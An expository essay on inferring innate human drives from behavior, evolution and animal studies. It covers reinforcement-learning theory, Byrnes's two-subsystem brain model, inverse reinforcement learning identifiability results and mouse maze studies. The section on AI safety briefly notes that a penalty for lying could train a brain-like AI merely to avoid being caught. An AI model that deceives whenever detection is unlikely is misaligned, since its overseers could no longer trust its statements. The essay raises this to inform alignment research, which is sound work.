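# Inferring innate human drives from behavior, animal studies and evolutionary theory, without a map of the brain circuits

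## What an innate drive is and what it would mean to specify one

An innate drive, or primary reward, is a built-in rule by which the brain counts some situations as good or bad before any learning about them. For example, it counts pain as bad and eating when hungry as good. People may also have built-in rules about one another, so that a friend's distress or a colleague's admiration matters to them for its own sake and not only for what it leads to. If such rules exist, there should be evidence of them in how infants and animals behave, in what evolution would have favored, and in what changes when a psychiatric condition alters someone's social life. How much researchers can infer from this evidence without a map of the brain's circuits depends on what a complete description of a drive would contain. Most of the vocabulary for such a description comes from reinforcement learning.

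### Reward and value

Reinforcement learning is the study of learning by trial and error, and the name belonged to psychology before computer scientists took it up. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, set out the formal version as a loop. An agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action, a reward follows, and the state changes. The reward is a number. The standard assumption is that the agent tries to maximize the expected sum of all rewards to come, usually with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

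r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The reward function is the rule that assigns a number to each situation. It contains no instructions about how to behave, so the learner has to work that out. It can also be very short. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes (2025), a physicist who moved into AI safety research, gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games. With a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, training makes it better at winning. Swapping the two signs makes the same learner get better at losing, which in Othello amounts to a different game. Byrnes regards innate drives as the brain's version of such a reward function.

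Most things people want are not in the reward function. A hungry infant needs no lessons to find milk good, but a coin is a piece of metal, and a child comes to want coins because coins have led to sweets. The coin has a learned value: the worth that something acquires because it has predicted reward. In the formal theory, the value V of a state is the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect from that state onward. A widely used method for estimating it, temporal difference learning, corrects each estimate by an error:

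δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

Suppose a sweet gives a reward of 10, γ is 0.9, and the child moves each estimate halfway toward its target. The first time a coin buys a sweet, the coin's value is zero, so the error is 10 and the value rises to 5. The next purchase raises it to 7.5, and further purchases bring it close to 10. Now the child gets a coin for doing a chore. No sweet has arrived, so r is zero, but the error is still 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the child learns to like the chore as if the coin were itself a reward. Psychologists had long known this effect as second-order conditioning, in which a new cue gains power from a cue the animal has already learned about. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) lists it among the facts that temporal difference learning explained and the leading earlier model did not.

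This makes innate drives hard to spot. People work for both food and money, and their effort usually looks much the same. We can tell that money's value is learned because it fades when money no longer buys anything. Praise is harder to classify. A child who works for a parent's approval may have a built-in reward for approval, or may have learned that approval comes before hugs and dinner.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

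Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, striatum, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, small structures deep in the brain that also manage breathing, temperature and sleep. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026), a chapter of his online series on brain-like AI, he proposes that the Learning Subsystem's signals are initially no more useful to the animal than random ones, and become useful only as it learns. The Steering Subsystem works from birth, using circuitry laid down by the genome, and supplies rewards and other teaching signals. In this model, the innate drives are in the Steering Subsystem, while everything a person knows about the world, including what spiders and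 reputations are, is in the Learning Subsystem.

The claim is narrower than "blank slate", because the genome still fixes the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and how fast each region learns. Learning a behavior from scratch also doesn't make it less innate. Byrnes imagines a bird that hatches able to judge whether a song is good but not knowing how to sing one. It learns by trial and error, and most people would rightly call the resulting song innate.

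Byrnes's most concrete argument comes from anatomy. The adult cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, which mix incoming signals in combinations that appear to be random at small scale. A genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify each connection, and whatever receives randomly mixed signals has to learn what they mean. But Byrnes relies most on a looser argument, that he has spent years assuming the hypothesis and has kept finding good explanations of brain and behavior. That is weak evidence, because people can usually find explanations that fit a flexible framework.

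Cell biology provides some support for Byrnes's division. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) cite recent atlases of the mouse brain that show the greatest variety of neuron types in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the cortex, striatum and cerebellum repeat a few types many times. They compare the deep regions to tax software, which has many special rules for special cases, and argue that these regions serve as the animal's reward function. We would expect this pattern if Byrnes's division were right, but it is not quite independent confirmation, because Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with the idea of the subsystems. A cortex built from repeated parts could also still hold useful knowledge at birth.

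Many researchers think it does. Byrnes names the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker as likely opponents, along with the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum. All of them work in traditions that attribute innate knowledge or specialized modules to the mind. Brain scans of infants have not settled the dispute. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, O’Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) showed awake two-month-olds pictures from twelve categories. Usable scans from 101 infants showed that the visual cortex already grouped the pictures by category. *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy* (2026) reports regions that respond to scenes in babies under five months, after perhaps a few weeks of passive looking. Both studies found organization in the cortex earlier than many expected. But an artificial neural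 network that learned from images matched the two-month-olds' groupings, and O’Doherty and colleagues conclude that visual input alone could teach the features involved. *White matter connections of human ventral temporal cortex are organized by cytoarchitecture* (2025) finds that long-range wiring follows visual categories from birth, which is compatible with Byrnes's view because he counts large-scale wiring as innate. He would find it much harder to explain an infant cortex that did something useful before it had any chance to learn.

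The claim that the brain runs on reinforcement learning, the other half of the picture, is also disputed. Byrnes calls it "definitely controversial" and says the answer depends largely on how the term is defined. The brain does reinforcement learning if the term covers anything like the law of effect, the old finding that animals repeat actions that have brought good results, but not if it covers only the algorithms that computer scientists now publish under that label.

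The best-known evidence concerns dopamine, a chemical messenger. In 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported that 55 to 80 percent of the dopamine neurons they recorded in monkeys behaved like the error δ. These neurons fired more at an unexpected reward, less when an expected one failed to come, and no differently when a reward arrived on schedule. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) still treats that signal as a comparison of value estimates at successive moments. Dudhabhate and Costa reviewed three decades of follow-up research. They accept that the finding replicates extremely well but describe results that the theory cannot easily explain, including experiments in which dopamine drives learning with no reward present. They expect the field either to improve the framework significantly or to abandon it. Fox and Loewenstein question the underlying mathematics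 of value, which assumes, among other things, that the agent is indifferent to risk and discounts the future at a constant rate. Researchers have challenged each of these assumptions for real animals.

These objections mostly concern how a reward signal changes the learner. Even if dopamine turned out to carry something richer than δ, a built-in preference could still exist and shape what a child comes to want. Inferring drives without a map of the brain circuits requires only this weaker claim.

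### The symbol grounding problem

A fixed circuit can easily detect hunger, because dedicated nerves and hormones signal an empty stomach. Social drives are harder to explain this way. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes gives an example in which Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you are cute, and you feel a flush of pleasure. If Jun had named Fang instead, you might have reacted quite differently, even though the two remarks sound almost the same and the two thoughts have the same kinds of components.

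If the cortex learns from scratch, everything the listener knows about Jun, Xiu and cuteness consists of learned, unlabeled patterns, held in neurons that vary from person to person. The genome cannot connect "Xiu thinks I am cute" to a pleasure circuit because it cannot specify in advance where that thought will be. Learning the connection would not solve the problem, since a learner needs correct answers to train on, and something must already recognize the right moments to supply them. The symbol grounding problem, as it applies to drives, is how a genetically fixed circuit can react to a learned concept whose location in the brain is not fixed in advance. Adam Marblestone, who has written about Byrnes's theory in Asterisk, traces the name to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who asked more generally how symbols connect to things in the world.

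Anyone who rejects learning from scratch faces a milder version of this problem. If the cortex had an innate module for admiration, the genome could wire a drive to it, but no innate module would represent a particular person such as Xiu.

### Six levels of detail

"We know how this drive works" can mean at least six things. Fear of spiders illustrates them better than any social drive, because spiders look and move in characteristic ways. The details below follow Byrnes's account in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, much of which is conjecture.

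1. That the drive exists. Some built-in rule makes spiders, or something about them, count as bad. The rival possibility is that people pick up the whole fear from bites, stories and frightened parents.

2. What triggers it. "Spiders" is too tidy an answer. Byrnes proposes an innate detector for a rough pattern of shape and skittering motion, which would go off for centipedes and harmless spiders and would miss an odd-looking venomous spider that sat still. People also react when they imagine a spider or hear that one is behind them, so a full list of triggers has to include thoughts.

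3. How triggers and inner states combine into reward. A sighting raises physiological arousal, the bodily state of alertness, and it also counts as bad. Byrnes suggests that arousal may magnify whatever is good or bad about a situation. The penalty might then be something like the detector's output multiplied by arousal. Adding the two would be a different rule, and people built on either one would avoid spiders.

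4. How the brain computes the triggers. For a spider in plain view, fixed circuitry picks out simple patterns of blobs and movement. For a spider in the mind's eye, Byrnes proposes a "short-term predictor", a small learning device that takes in the cortex's current activity, guesses whether the brainstem's spider reaction is about to occur, and corrects itself by what happens next. After enough spiders its output can set off the reaction unaided. The concept "spider" never needs a label, so in this easy case the grounding problem has a solution.

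5. How the signal trains the learner. Someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears at the edge of their vision. A naive learning rule would attach the fear to Taylor Swift. Byrnes suggests that the sighting first drags attention to the spider, and that the predictor updates only while attention is on what the eyes are seeing. The fear then attaches to webs, centipedes and that corner of the basement.

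6. Which cells carry it out. For the detector, Byrnes's candidates are the superior colliculus, a visual area of the brainstem, or a small neighbor of it. For the predictor he looks to clusters of neurons in the amygdala, the lateral septum or the nucleus accumbens. He suspects that the chemical messenger acetylcholine has a part in the attention signal and says he does not know the details.

These levels can be studied in any order. In experiments that Chen and Macosko cite, stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, itch or nausea. Researchers can learn a lot about level 6 from such a result without learning the reward rule at level 3. Someone who observes behavior usually starts with the lower-numbered levels. A functional specification, which states what a drive responds to and what it rewards, needs the first three levels. It can also describe computation and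 training at levels 4 and 5, but it doesn't describe cells.

The scheme is similar to one in the vision scientist David Marr's book *Vision* (1982), but has more levels. Marr held that understanding an information-processing system requires answering three kinds of question: what it computes and why, what representations and procedure it uses, and what it is physically made of. His example was a cash register. It adds, because addition is the right way to combine prices. It may do so on decimal digits, carrying from right to left, and its parts may be metal wheels or transistors. Levels 1 to 3 correspond roughly to Marr's computational level, levels 4 and 5 to his level of representation and algorithm, and level 6 to his hardware level.

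The fit is loose in two ways. First, Marr's top level includes the reason for a computation, which for a drive means its evolutionary purpose, but one can specify a drive's trigger and reward exactly without knowing why natural selection favored it. Second, a drive involves one part that issues reward and another that learns from it, whereas a cash register is a single device. The learning part is the reason for the separate training level.

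Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected, and Byrnes makes a similar point about his own diagrams. One diagram includes a quantity that tracks whether another person seems pleased or displeased. Byrnes notes that in a real hypothalamus, this quantity might have no cell group of its own, or it might correspond to two groups that inhibit each other. Even if we settled levels 1 to 5, we still wouldn't know how cells implement the drive.

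### What would count as an answer

The question matters to AI safety because some researchers expect future systems to learn roughly as the brain does. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes notes that the source code of such a system would have a "reward function slot" that its programmers could fill with whatever they liked. He argues that the wrong reward function would produce a system callously indifferent to human welfare, and that nobody yet knows the right one. Obvious candidates go wrong. For example, a penalty for lying would in effect be a penalty for getting caught, because the code can respond only to lies it detects.

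Byrnes thinks innate drives are the ultimate reason people at least sometimes come to care about one another. He wants to know which drives are responsible, and his two main candidates are Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. The argument depends on the kind of AI people build. Marblestone, who is sympathetic, grants that if general intelligence arrives by a quite different design, Byrnes's model of the brain has little to offer AI safety.

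Byrnes also says what a good answer would look like: legible pseudocode, meaning a program written plainly enough for a person to read, that fits three bodies of evidence at the same time. It has to match behavior, everyday experience included. It has to make evolutionary sense. And it has to come with a neuroscientific account of how neurons run it. For the spider, a fragment in that style might read:

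```
signal = larger of (skittering shape in view, predictor output)
if signal is strong:
    raise arousal
    turn eyes and attention toward the source
    subtract (signal × arousal) from reward
```

Behavioral evidence helps test whether these lines produce what frightened people do, and evolutionary reasoning helps assess whether ancestors who ran them would have left more descendants. The neuroscientific requirement is the hardest to meet, because the author must say where each quantity is found in the brain and how it gets there. Byrnes has not met it for any human social drive. Marblestone judges the theory "far from validated in its details" and thinks testing it properly would take very large brain-mapping projects.

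The less demanding alternative is to require only that a specification fit the evidence from behavior and evolution. Evidence from infants and animals is available now, as are evolutionary arguments, and a programmer does not need to know where a cell group is in the hypothalamus. The drawback is that more programs meet this standard. Philosophers of science call this problem underdetermination, meaning that several different mechanisms fit all the available evidence. For example, a program that multiplies the signal by arousal and one that adds the two may both fit.

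A rule can fit what people do and make evolutionary sense and still be plainly wrong. One example is "If the person is thinking about a spider, subtract ten." On Byrnes's picture, no genome could build this rule, because a fixed circuit has no way to read the thought. A programmer would have the same problem with a brain-like AI, whose concepts would also be learned and unlabeled. So an account based on behavior and evolution also needs at least one fact about the brain, which is that the rule must run on signals a fixed circuit could receive. Knowing this doesn't require a map of the circuits. Whether we can infer drives without more neuroscience than that depends on how many different reward functions would produce the same behavior.

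## What behavior can and cannot reveal about a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer an agent's reward function from its behavior. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, posed the problem in 1998. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, suggested using inverse reinforcement learning, among other things, to find the reward function that a "natural system", such as an animal, is optimizing. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) list inferring the brain's reward functions as one way neuroscience might make AI safer, with inverse reinforcement learning as one of the tools. The theory is well developed, and much of it consists of proofs about what behavior cannot reveal about a reward function.

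### A reward of zero fits any behavior

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent looks for a good policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, given an environment and a reward function. In the inverse problem, an observer knows the policy and the environment and looks for a reward function that would make the policy optimal. Knowing the environment means knowing the probability P(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′.

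Ng and Russell began with the case in which reward depends only on the state. Call the action that the agent takes in each state a\*. Oh, in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives their condition in a few lines. The policy is optimal if, for every state s and every alternative action a,

Σ P(s′|s,a\*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

where the sums run over the possible next states and V is the value of a state under the agent's policy. So the chosen action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. Now set the reward to zero everywhere. Every V is then zero, the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, and the policy passes, whatever it is. A baby to whom nothing mattered would have no reason to behave differently from the way babies do behave. Any constant reward passes too.

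Ng and Russell treated this degeneracy as the key issue and suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats its rivals by the widest margin. That gives an answer, but we have no particular reason to think evolution produced rewards with wide margins.

Most later methods rule out the zero reward by assuming that the agent is a little noisy. It chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the reward it can expect after that action and λ sets the amount of noise. Under a zero reward, such an agent would choose at random, so a zero reward can't explain a baby that reliably prefers cooing to silence. The choice frequencies also give the size of the preference in units of λ. If the baby coos three times as often as it stays silent, the Q-value of cooing is higher by λ ln 3, or about 1.1λ.

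What the frequencies reveal, though, is only how actions compare within one state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much this leaves open. Take any noisy policy π and assign to every state any value v you like. There is always exactly one reward function f that produces both:

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

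Behavior alone cannot fully determine a reward function, because the function has more unknowns than the animal's policy can fix. With n states and k actions, the reward function consists of n × k numbers, but the policy supplies only n × (k − 1), because the action probabilities in each state must add up to one. In a maze with 127 places and four possible moves, the policy fixes 381 combinations of the 508 unknown rewards, leaving 127 free, one for each place. Even with unlimited data, an observer would not know which places the animal found rewarding and which it merely passed through on the way to something else.

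### Smiles or milk

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a baby's coo brings a smile from its mother with probability 0.8, and that a smile brings milk with probability 0.5. We can ignore discounting because this all happens within a minute or so. If smiles are innately worth 1 and milk is worth nothing, cooing has a value of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If milk is instead innately worth 2 and smiles are worth nothing, cooing has a value of 0.8 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.8. Both hypotheses predict the same amount of cooing, so watching the baby for longer will not help us choose between them. More generally, if a smile is innately worth s and milk is worth m, every pair with s + 0.5m = 1 gives cooing the same value.

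Now suppose the mother starts feeding on a fixed schedule. She smiles as often as before, but smiles no longer bring milk. Cooing keeps its value of 0.8 if smiles are worth 1, but its value falls to 0 if only milk matters.

However, the cooing falls only once the baby has relearned what a smile is worth. When milk still followed half the smiles, a smile had a learned value of 1 for the milk-loving baby, because milk was worth 2. If each smile without milk halves this learned value, it will be 0.125 after three such smiles, and the baby will have kept cooing for smiles in the meantime. An observer who stopped watching after the first smile without milk would wrongly conclude that the baby liked smiles for their own sake.

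The same experiment can separate the values of two rewards when the baby likes both. When no milk follows, cooing is worth 0.8s, where s is the value of a smile. If the value of cooing settles at 0.4, a smile must be worth 0.5 and milk must be worth 1, because there are now two equations for two unknowns. But the observer had to think of smiles and milk as the candidates. If the baby might also like its mother's voice or being picked up, there are more unknowns, and each requires another change in which events follow which.

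### Bonuses that cancel out

Some differences between reward functions would survive any number of such experiments. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied shaping, the practice of giving a learner extra rewards to help it along. Badly chosen extras distract the learner from the real task. Extras of the following form never do:

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

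Here Φ, the potential, is any function that gives each state a number, with zero for states in which the episode ends. The agent gets a bonus for entering a state with high potential and pays it back on leaving. Add up the discounted extras over a sequence of T steps, and all the intermediate terms cancel:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) completes the proof by noting that the γᵀ term shrinks to nothing as T grows and that the starting state does not depend on the policy. Shaping therefore shifts the total reward of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. The proof does not use the probabilities of moving from one state to another, so the result holds in every environment. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent going round in circles may collect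 a positive bonus at some steps, or even at each one, but cannot raise its total by doing so. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that apart from rescaling, any other kind of extra reward can change the best policy unless one assumes more about the environment.

To see what this means for the baby, start with milk worth 2 and give the smile a potential of 1. A smile now pays 1. If milk follows, the baby gets 2 − 1 = 1 more, and if no milk follows, it loses 1, which is a bit like disappointment. The value of cooing under this rule and three others, after the baby has learned, is:

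| Innate rule | Milk follows half of smiles | Milk never follows | Milk always follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile worth 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Milk worth 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Milk worth 2, plus a smile bonus of 1 that the baby pays back | 0.8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Milk worth 2, plus a smile bonus of 1 that the baby keeps | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

The baby whose bonus for smiles is exactly cancelled by a later penalty has a built-in reaction to smiles, and a full description of its drives would have to include that reaction. Yet in any environment an experimenter could devise, its settled behavior would match that of a baby with no interest in smiles. A bonus that isn't cancelled clearly affects behavior. The theorem's practical importance therefore depends on whether brains contain bonuses that later penalties exactly cancel. There is little reason to expect evolution to be so exact, and inexact cancellation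 would leave a trace in behavior.

But a brain could end up in the same position more naturally, by starting with different value estimates. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two learners that both keep a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. One receives the shaping bonus, while the other receives no bonus but starts with estimates that are higher by Φ(s). Wiewiora showed that when the two have the same experiences, they correct their estimates by the same amount at every step. If they also choose actions by comparing estimates within a state, as nearly all standard learners do, both have the same probability of taking any given action next. Nobody could then tell them apart by their behavior, even by watching from the first day. An innate reward for smiles that is later subtracted is therefore equivalent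 to an innate expectation that smiles lead to something good.

Whether the genome could supply such an expectation depends on how the brain works. If the cortex learns from scratch, as Byrnes proposes, a newborn could hardly have expectations about smiles, and an early interest in them would have to come from a reward. A researcher who thinks the cortex has built-in knowledge can explain the same interest as the result of either a reward or an innate expectation. The equivalence also holds only imperfectly for real animals. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls its conditions unrealistically strict, and Wiewiora's proof covers learners that store a separate number for each state, whereas a baby generalizes from one face to another.

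The shaping formula has the same form as the prediction error δ, with Φ in place of the learned value V. Anyone trying to infer rewards from dopamine signals has to account for this similarity.

The rule "smile worth 1" also differs from the rule with repayment in how it distributes reward among the outcomes of a smile. When milk follows half of smiles, the baby that repays its bonus has an even chance of +1 or −1 after each smile, which averages zero. Replacing both outcomes with zero gives exactly "smile worth 1". In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call this kind of change S′-redistribution, because it moves reward among the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. They proved that the complete policy of a noisily rational agent in one environment determines its reward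 function only up to shaping and S′-redistribution. A perfectly optimal agent's behavior reveals less, because it shows which action is best but not by how much.

Skalse and colleagues also found that this ambiguity is harmless to someone who only wants to compute the best policy for the same environment, because all the candidate reward functions agree there. It can do great harm in a different environment. They proved that for any two environments, and any expected rewards one chooses for the actions whose consequences differ between them, some reward function fits the first environment perfectly and gives those expected rewards in the second. The smile and milk hypotheses are a mild case, since they agree at 0.8 in one environment but give 0.8 and 0 in the other. The theorem assumes that rewards can depend on the next state as well as the current one. Still, it applies fairly well to an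 AI designer who observes drives in human families and then installs them in a machine whose circumstances are nothing like a baby's.

Other kinds of data would constrain the reward function further. According to Skalse and colleagues, noisy comparisons between any two stretches of experience, including very short ones, would determine the reward for every transition that can occur. Infants and mice cannot give such comparisons systematically. Adults can, but their answers would presumably reflect what they have learned to value as well as innate rewards.

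### Agents that make mistakes

These inferences assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants, apart from random errors. But people misjudge, forget and put things off in systematic ways, so an observer who mistakes a bad habit for a preference will infer the wrong reward.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treated behavior as the result of a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy p(R). Without assumptions about the planner, any reward function is compatible with any behavior, because a planner might produce that behavior while ignoring the reward.

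Preferring the simplest explanation of behavior does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and found that absurd pairs are among the simplest. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that always outputs the observed policy. Another gives the person a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do, and has them plan one step ahead. Either pair takes a program hardly longer than the one for the policy itself. A realistic account takes a longer program because it has to include a great deal of detail about human error. For example, irrelevant digits from a person's social security number affect how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine.

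If a baby wants smiles and competently pursues them, its behavior also fits a baby that hates smiles and is perfectly incompetent at avoiding them. The program for the second baby is only slightly longer, because it is the program for the first with two minus signs added. Changing the environment may not help distinguish them, because the incompetent planner can fail in every environment.

These results are strong, but they apply to an observer who has only behavior and a preference for short programs. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people routinely judge what others want and often agree, so people must share further assumptions about what counts as roughly rational. They also acknowledge that their argument for the complexity of realistic explanations is mostly qualitative. For innate drives, one further assumption is that animals tend to repeat what has been rewarded, which rules out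 the perfectly incompetent baby. Evolutionary reasoning alone cannot rule out that baby, because natural selection acts on what an animal does, and the two babies do the same things. The assumption has to come from knowing something about how brains learn, but it does not require a circuit map.

A realistic observer would have a nearly correct model of human error. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved two theorems that support opposite answers to whether such a model yields a nearly correct reward function. They described the reward function by a list of parameters θ and measured the gap between the assumed and the true behavior by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

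The first theorem shows that an almost correct model of human behavior can still lead to a badly wrong inferred reward. For any environment with continuous actions, any set of observations and any assumed model, this can happen with a possible human whose behavior differs from the model by as little as you like, in every state and under every reward. The squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate reward functions, so it has no limit if the candidates can be arbitrarily far apart. The proof alters the person's behavior at exactly the actions that the observer happened to record, a coincidence that Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

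For their second theorem they added a condition, strong log-concavity, which roughly means that raising the reward for something never makes a person choose it less. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate got better. Under this condition,

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. With c = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, and halving the divergence halves the limit. In tests on small grid worlds and on Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, simulated biases and a bias derived from real players mostly behaved as this theorem would suggest.

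Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails. Failures also seem likely in social behavior. For example, a shy child may hide more from a visitor the more the child likes the visitor. The theorems also assume that the data would identify the reward uniquely if the model were right, so shaping and redistribution are additional problems.

### Changing the environment and watching the learner

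Separating smiles from milk required a second environment, and Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Suppose two noisily rational agents share a reward function but live in environments with different transition probabilities, or discount the future at different rates. If the two situations differ enough, in a sense they define precisely, the agents' policies together determine the reward function up to an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also finds that no observation of policies can determine this constant, but the constant doesn't affect behavior when the agent survives whatever it does.

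This result is compatible with Ng and colleagues' finding that a shaping bonus stays hidden in every environment, because the two make different assumptions about reward. Cao and colleagues assume that reward depends only on the current state and the action, whereas a shaping bonus also depends on the state that follows. In the example, the baby that repays its bonus gets an average of 0 after a smile while milk follows half the time, and −1 after milk stops. Described in terms of states and actions alone, its reward function has changed, so it does not count as one agent in two environments. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) connects the two results explicitly, stating that identification fails when one shaping bonus in the first environment and another in the second lead to the same reward function. Whether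 several environments are enough to identify a real brain's reward function therefore depends on whether its rewards respond to situations or to changes between them. Relief and disappointment suggest that changes matter at least sometimes.

The environments must also differ enough for an observer to detect the effect. If milk follows 45 percent of smiles instead of 50, the value of cooing under the milk hypothesis drops only from 0.8 to 0.72, which an observer could easily miss in noisy data. An observer who can design the environments can do much better. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes a procedure in which the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, so doubling the states adds a fixed number of experiments. Experimenters can design environments for mice to some extent, but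 for babies they mostly have to use the ones that families provide.

Watching a baby learn can also help distinguish between explanations that look the same once learning has finished. If smiles give the baby a reward of 1, it should begin cooing for them as soon as it discovers that cooing works. If it only wants milk, it should do so only after smiles have come to predict milk. A baby born expecting smiles to be good should coo for them early, but lose interest if nothing good follows.

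*Learning from a Learner* (Jacq et al., 2019) turns this into a method. An observer watches an agent whose policy is still improving and reconstructs the reward from the changes between successive policies. When the agent shifts toward an action, it has found that action better than the alternatives under its previous policy. These shifts again show only how actions compare within a state, so they can't rule out a shaping bonus. Wiewiora's result adds another limit. Early behavior can show that a baby has some built-in response to smiles, but not whether that response comes from a reward that is later canceled out or from an expectation of reward. A reward that isn't canceled out is easier to identify because it would affect both the baby's early behavior and the behavior it eventually settles into.

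### Worms, mice and a maze

Researchers have applied these methods to several animals. Yamaguchi and colleagues (2018) studied the roundworm *C. elegans*, which remembers the temperature at which it grew up. Worms raised with food at a given temperature later move toward it, and worms starved at that temperature avoid it. The researchers recorded worms crawling on a surface with a temperature gradient, then inferred which combinations of temperature and temperature change the worms acted as if they valued. The fed worms' behavior depended on both quantities, and they either headed for the familiar temperature or crawled along a line of constant temperature. The starved worms' behavior depended on temperature alone.

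The usual test case for mice is a set of recordings by Rosenberg and colleagues (2021). *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) describes the design. Ten mice with restricted access to water explored a labyrinth of 127 locations in darkness for seven hours. One end point supplied water, at most once every 90 seconds. The mice could move freely between the labyrinth and their home cage through the entrance. Analysts usually cut the recordings into 238 stretches of 500 steps.

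A single fixed reward function describes these mice poorly, because a mouse's goals change once it has drunk. Ashwood and colleagues (2022) therefore modeled the reward as a mixture of maps, each assigning a reward to every place in the maze, with weights that change smoothly over time. Sheng and colleagues object that mice appear to switch strategies abruptly. Ke and colleagues (2025) introduced SWIRL, a model in which the animal switches among several distinct reward functions. The chance of a switch depends on the animal's current state, and the rewards depend on its recent history. That history has to be short, because tracking just two locations raises the number of states from 127 to 127² = 16,129. Sheng and colleagues instead used a small neural network that summarizes everything the mouse has done so far and outputs a probability for each reward function.

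With three reward functions, their model produced one whose best route runs from the entrance to the water, one whose best route leads back to the entrance, and one with no clear destination. They labeled these water, home and explore. On recordings held back from training, the model scored an average log-likelihood of −0.65 per step, against −0.73 for SWIRL. That corresponds to a typical probability of about 52 percent for the moves the mice made, compared with 48 percent for SWIRL and 25 percent for guessing among four moves.

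Sheng and colleagues themselves set the number of reward functions at three. The fit kept improving as they added more, from −0.87 with one to −0.65 with three, −0.59 with four and −0.52 with six. They see a plateau from four onward and chose three because the task contains two obvious events, drinking and going home, and because SWIRL's main results also use three. These are reasonable grounds, but they don't show that a mouse has three motives.

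*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) describes mouse behavior as a changing blend of recurring patterns and infers a time-varying reward from that blend. The inference works only when the states are discrete, so the method recovers rewards for maze navigation but not for free movement. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inferred rewards from mice moving freely in an arena with no set task, and these rewards correlated at about 0.3 with measured dopamine.

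### Innate rewards or current goals

The rewards recovered in the maze studies are best described as current goals. The states in these studies are places, so the rewards are attached to places, and no mouse is born with a reward for a particular end point in a laboratory labyrinth. The mice learned that water was there. We know from other evidence that water is innately rewarding to a thirsty mouse, and the researchers already knew this when they named the map. Other evidence would also be needed to tell whether "home" reflects a built-in reward for shelter, a learned association with food, or both. The method cannot discover an innate drive if the description of the states leaves out what that drive responds to.

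Sheng and colleagues also ran their model on recordings of robot arms that people were operating by remote control. It divided the recordings into approaching, grasping, carrying and idling, each with its own reward function. The researchers take this as a sign that switching between goals is a general feature of purposeful behavior. They may well be right, but grasping a spatula is not an innate drive. The method finds this kind of structure wherever it exists, whether the goals come from the genome, a lifetime of learning or an experimenter's instructions.

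A worm's preferred temperature is learned, because it depends on where the worm grew up. Across different upbringings, though, worms seek temperatures that went with food and avoid those that went with hunger. That pattern is much closer to an innate rule than any single worm's preference. An observer could therefore treat upbringing as the environment and look for one built-in reward function that, together with learning, would produce all the different adult goals. This requires a model of how the animal learns as well as how it acts. A related approach works in the opposite direction, using simulated evolution to search for suitable rewards.

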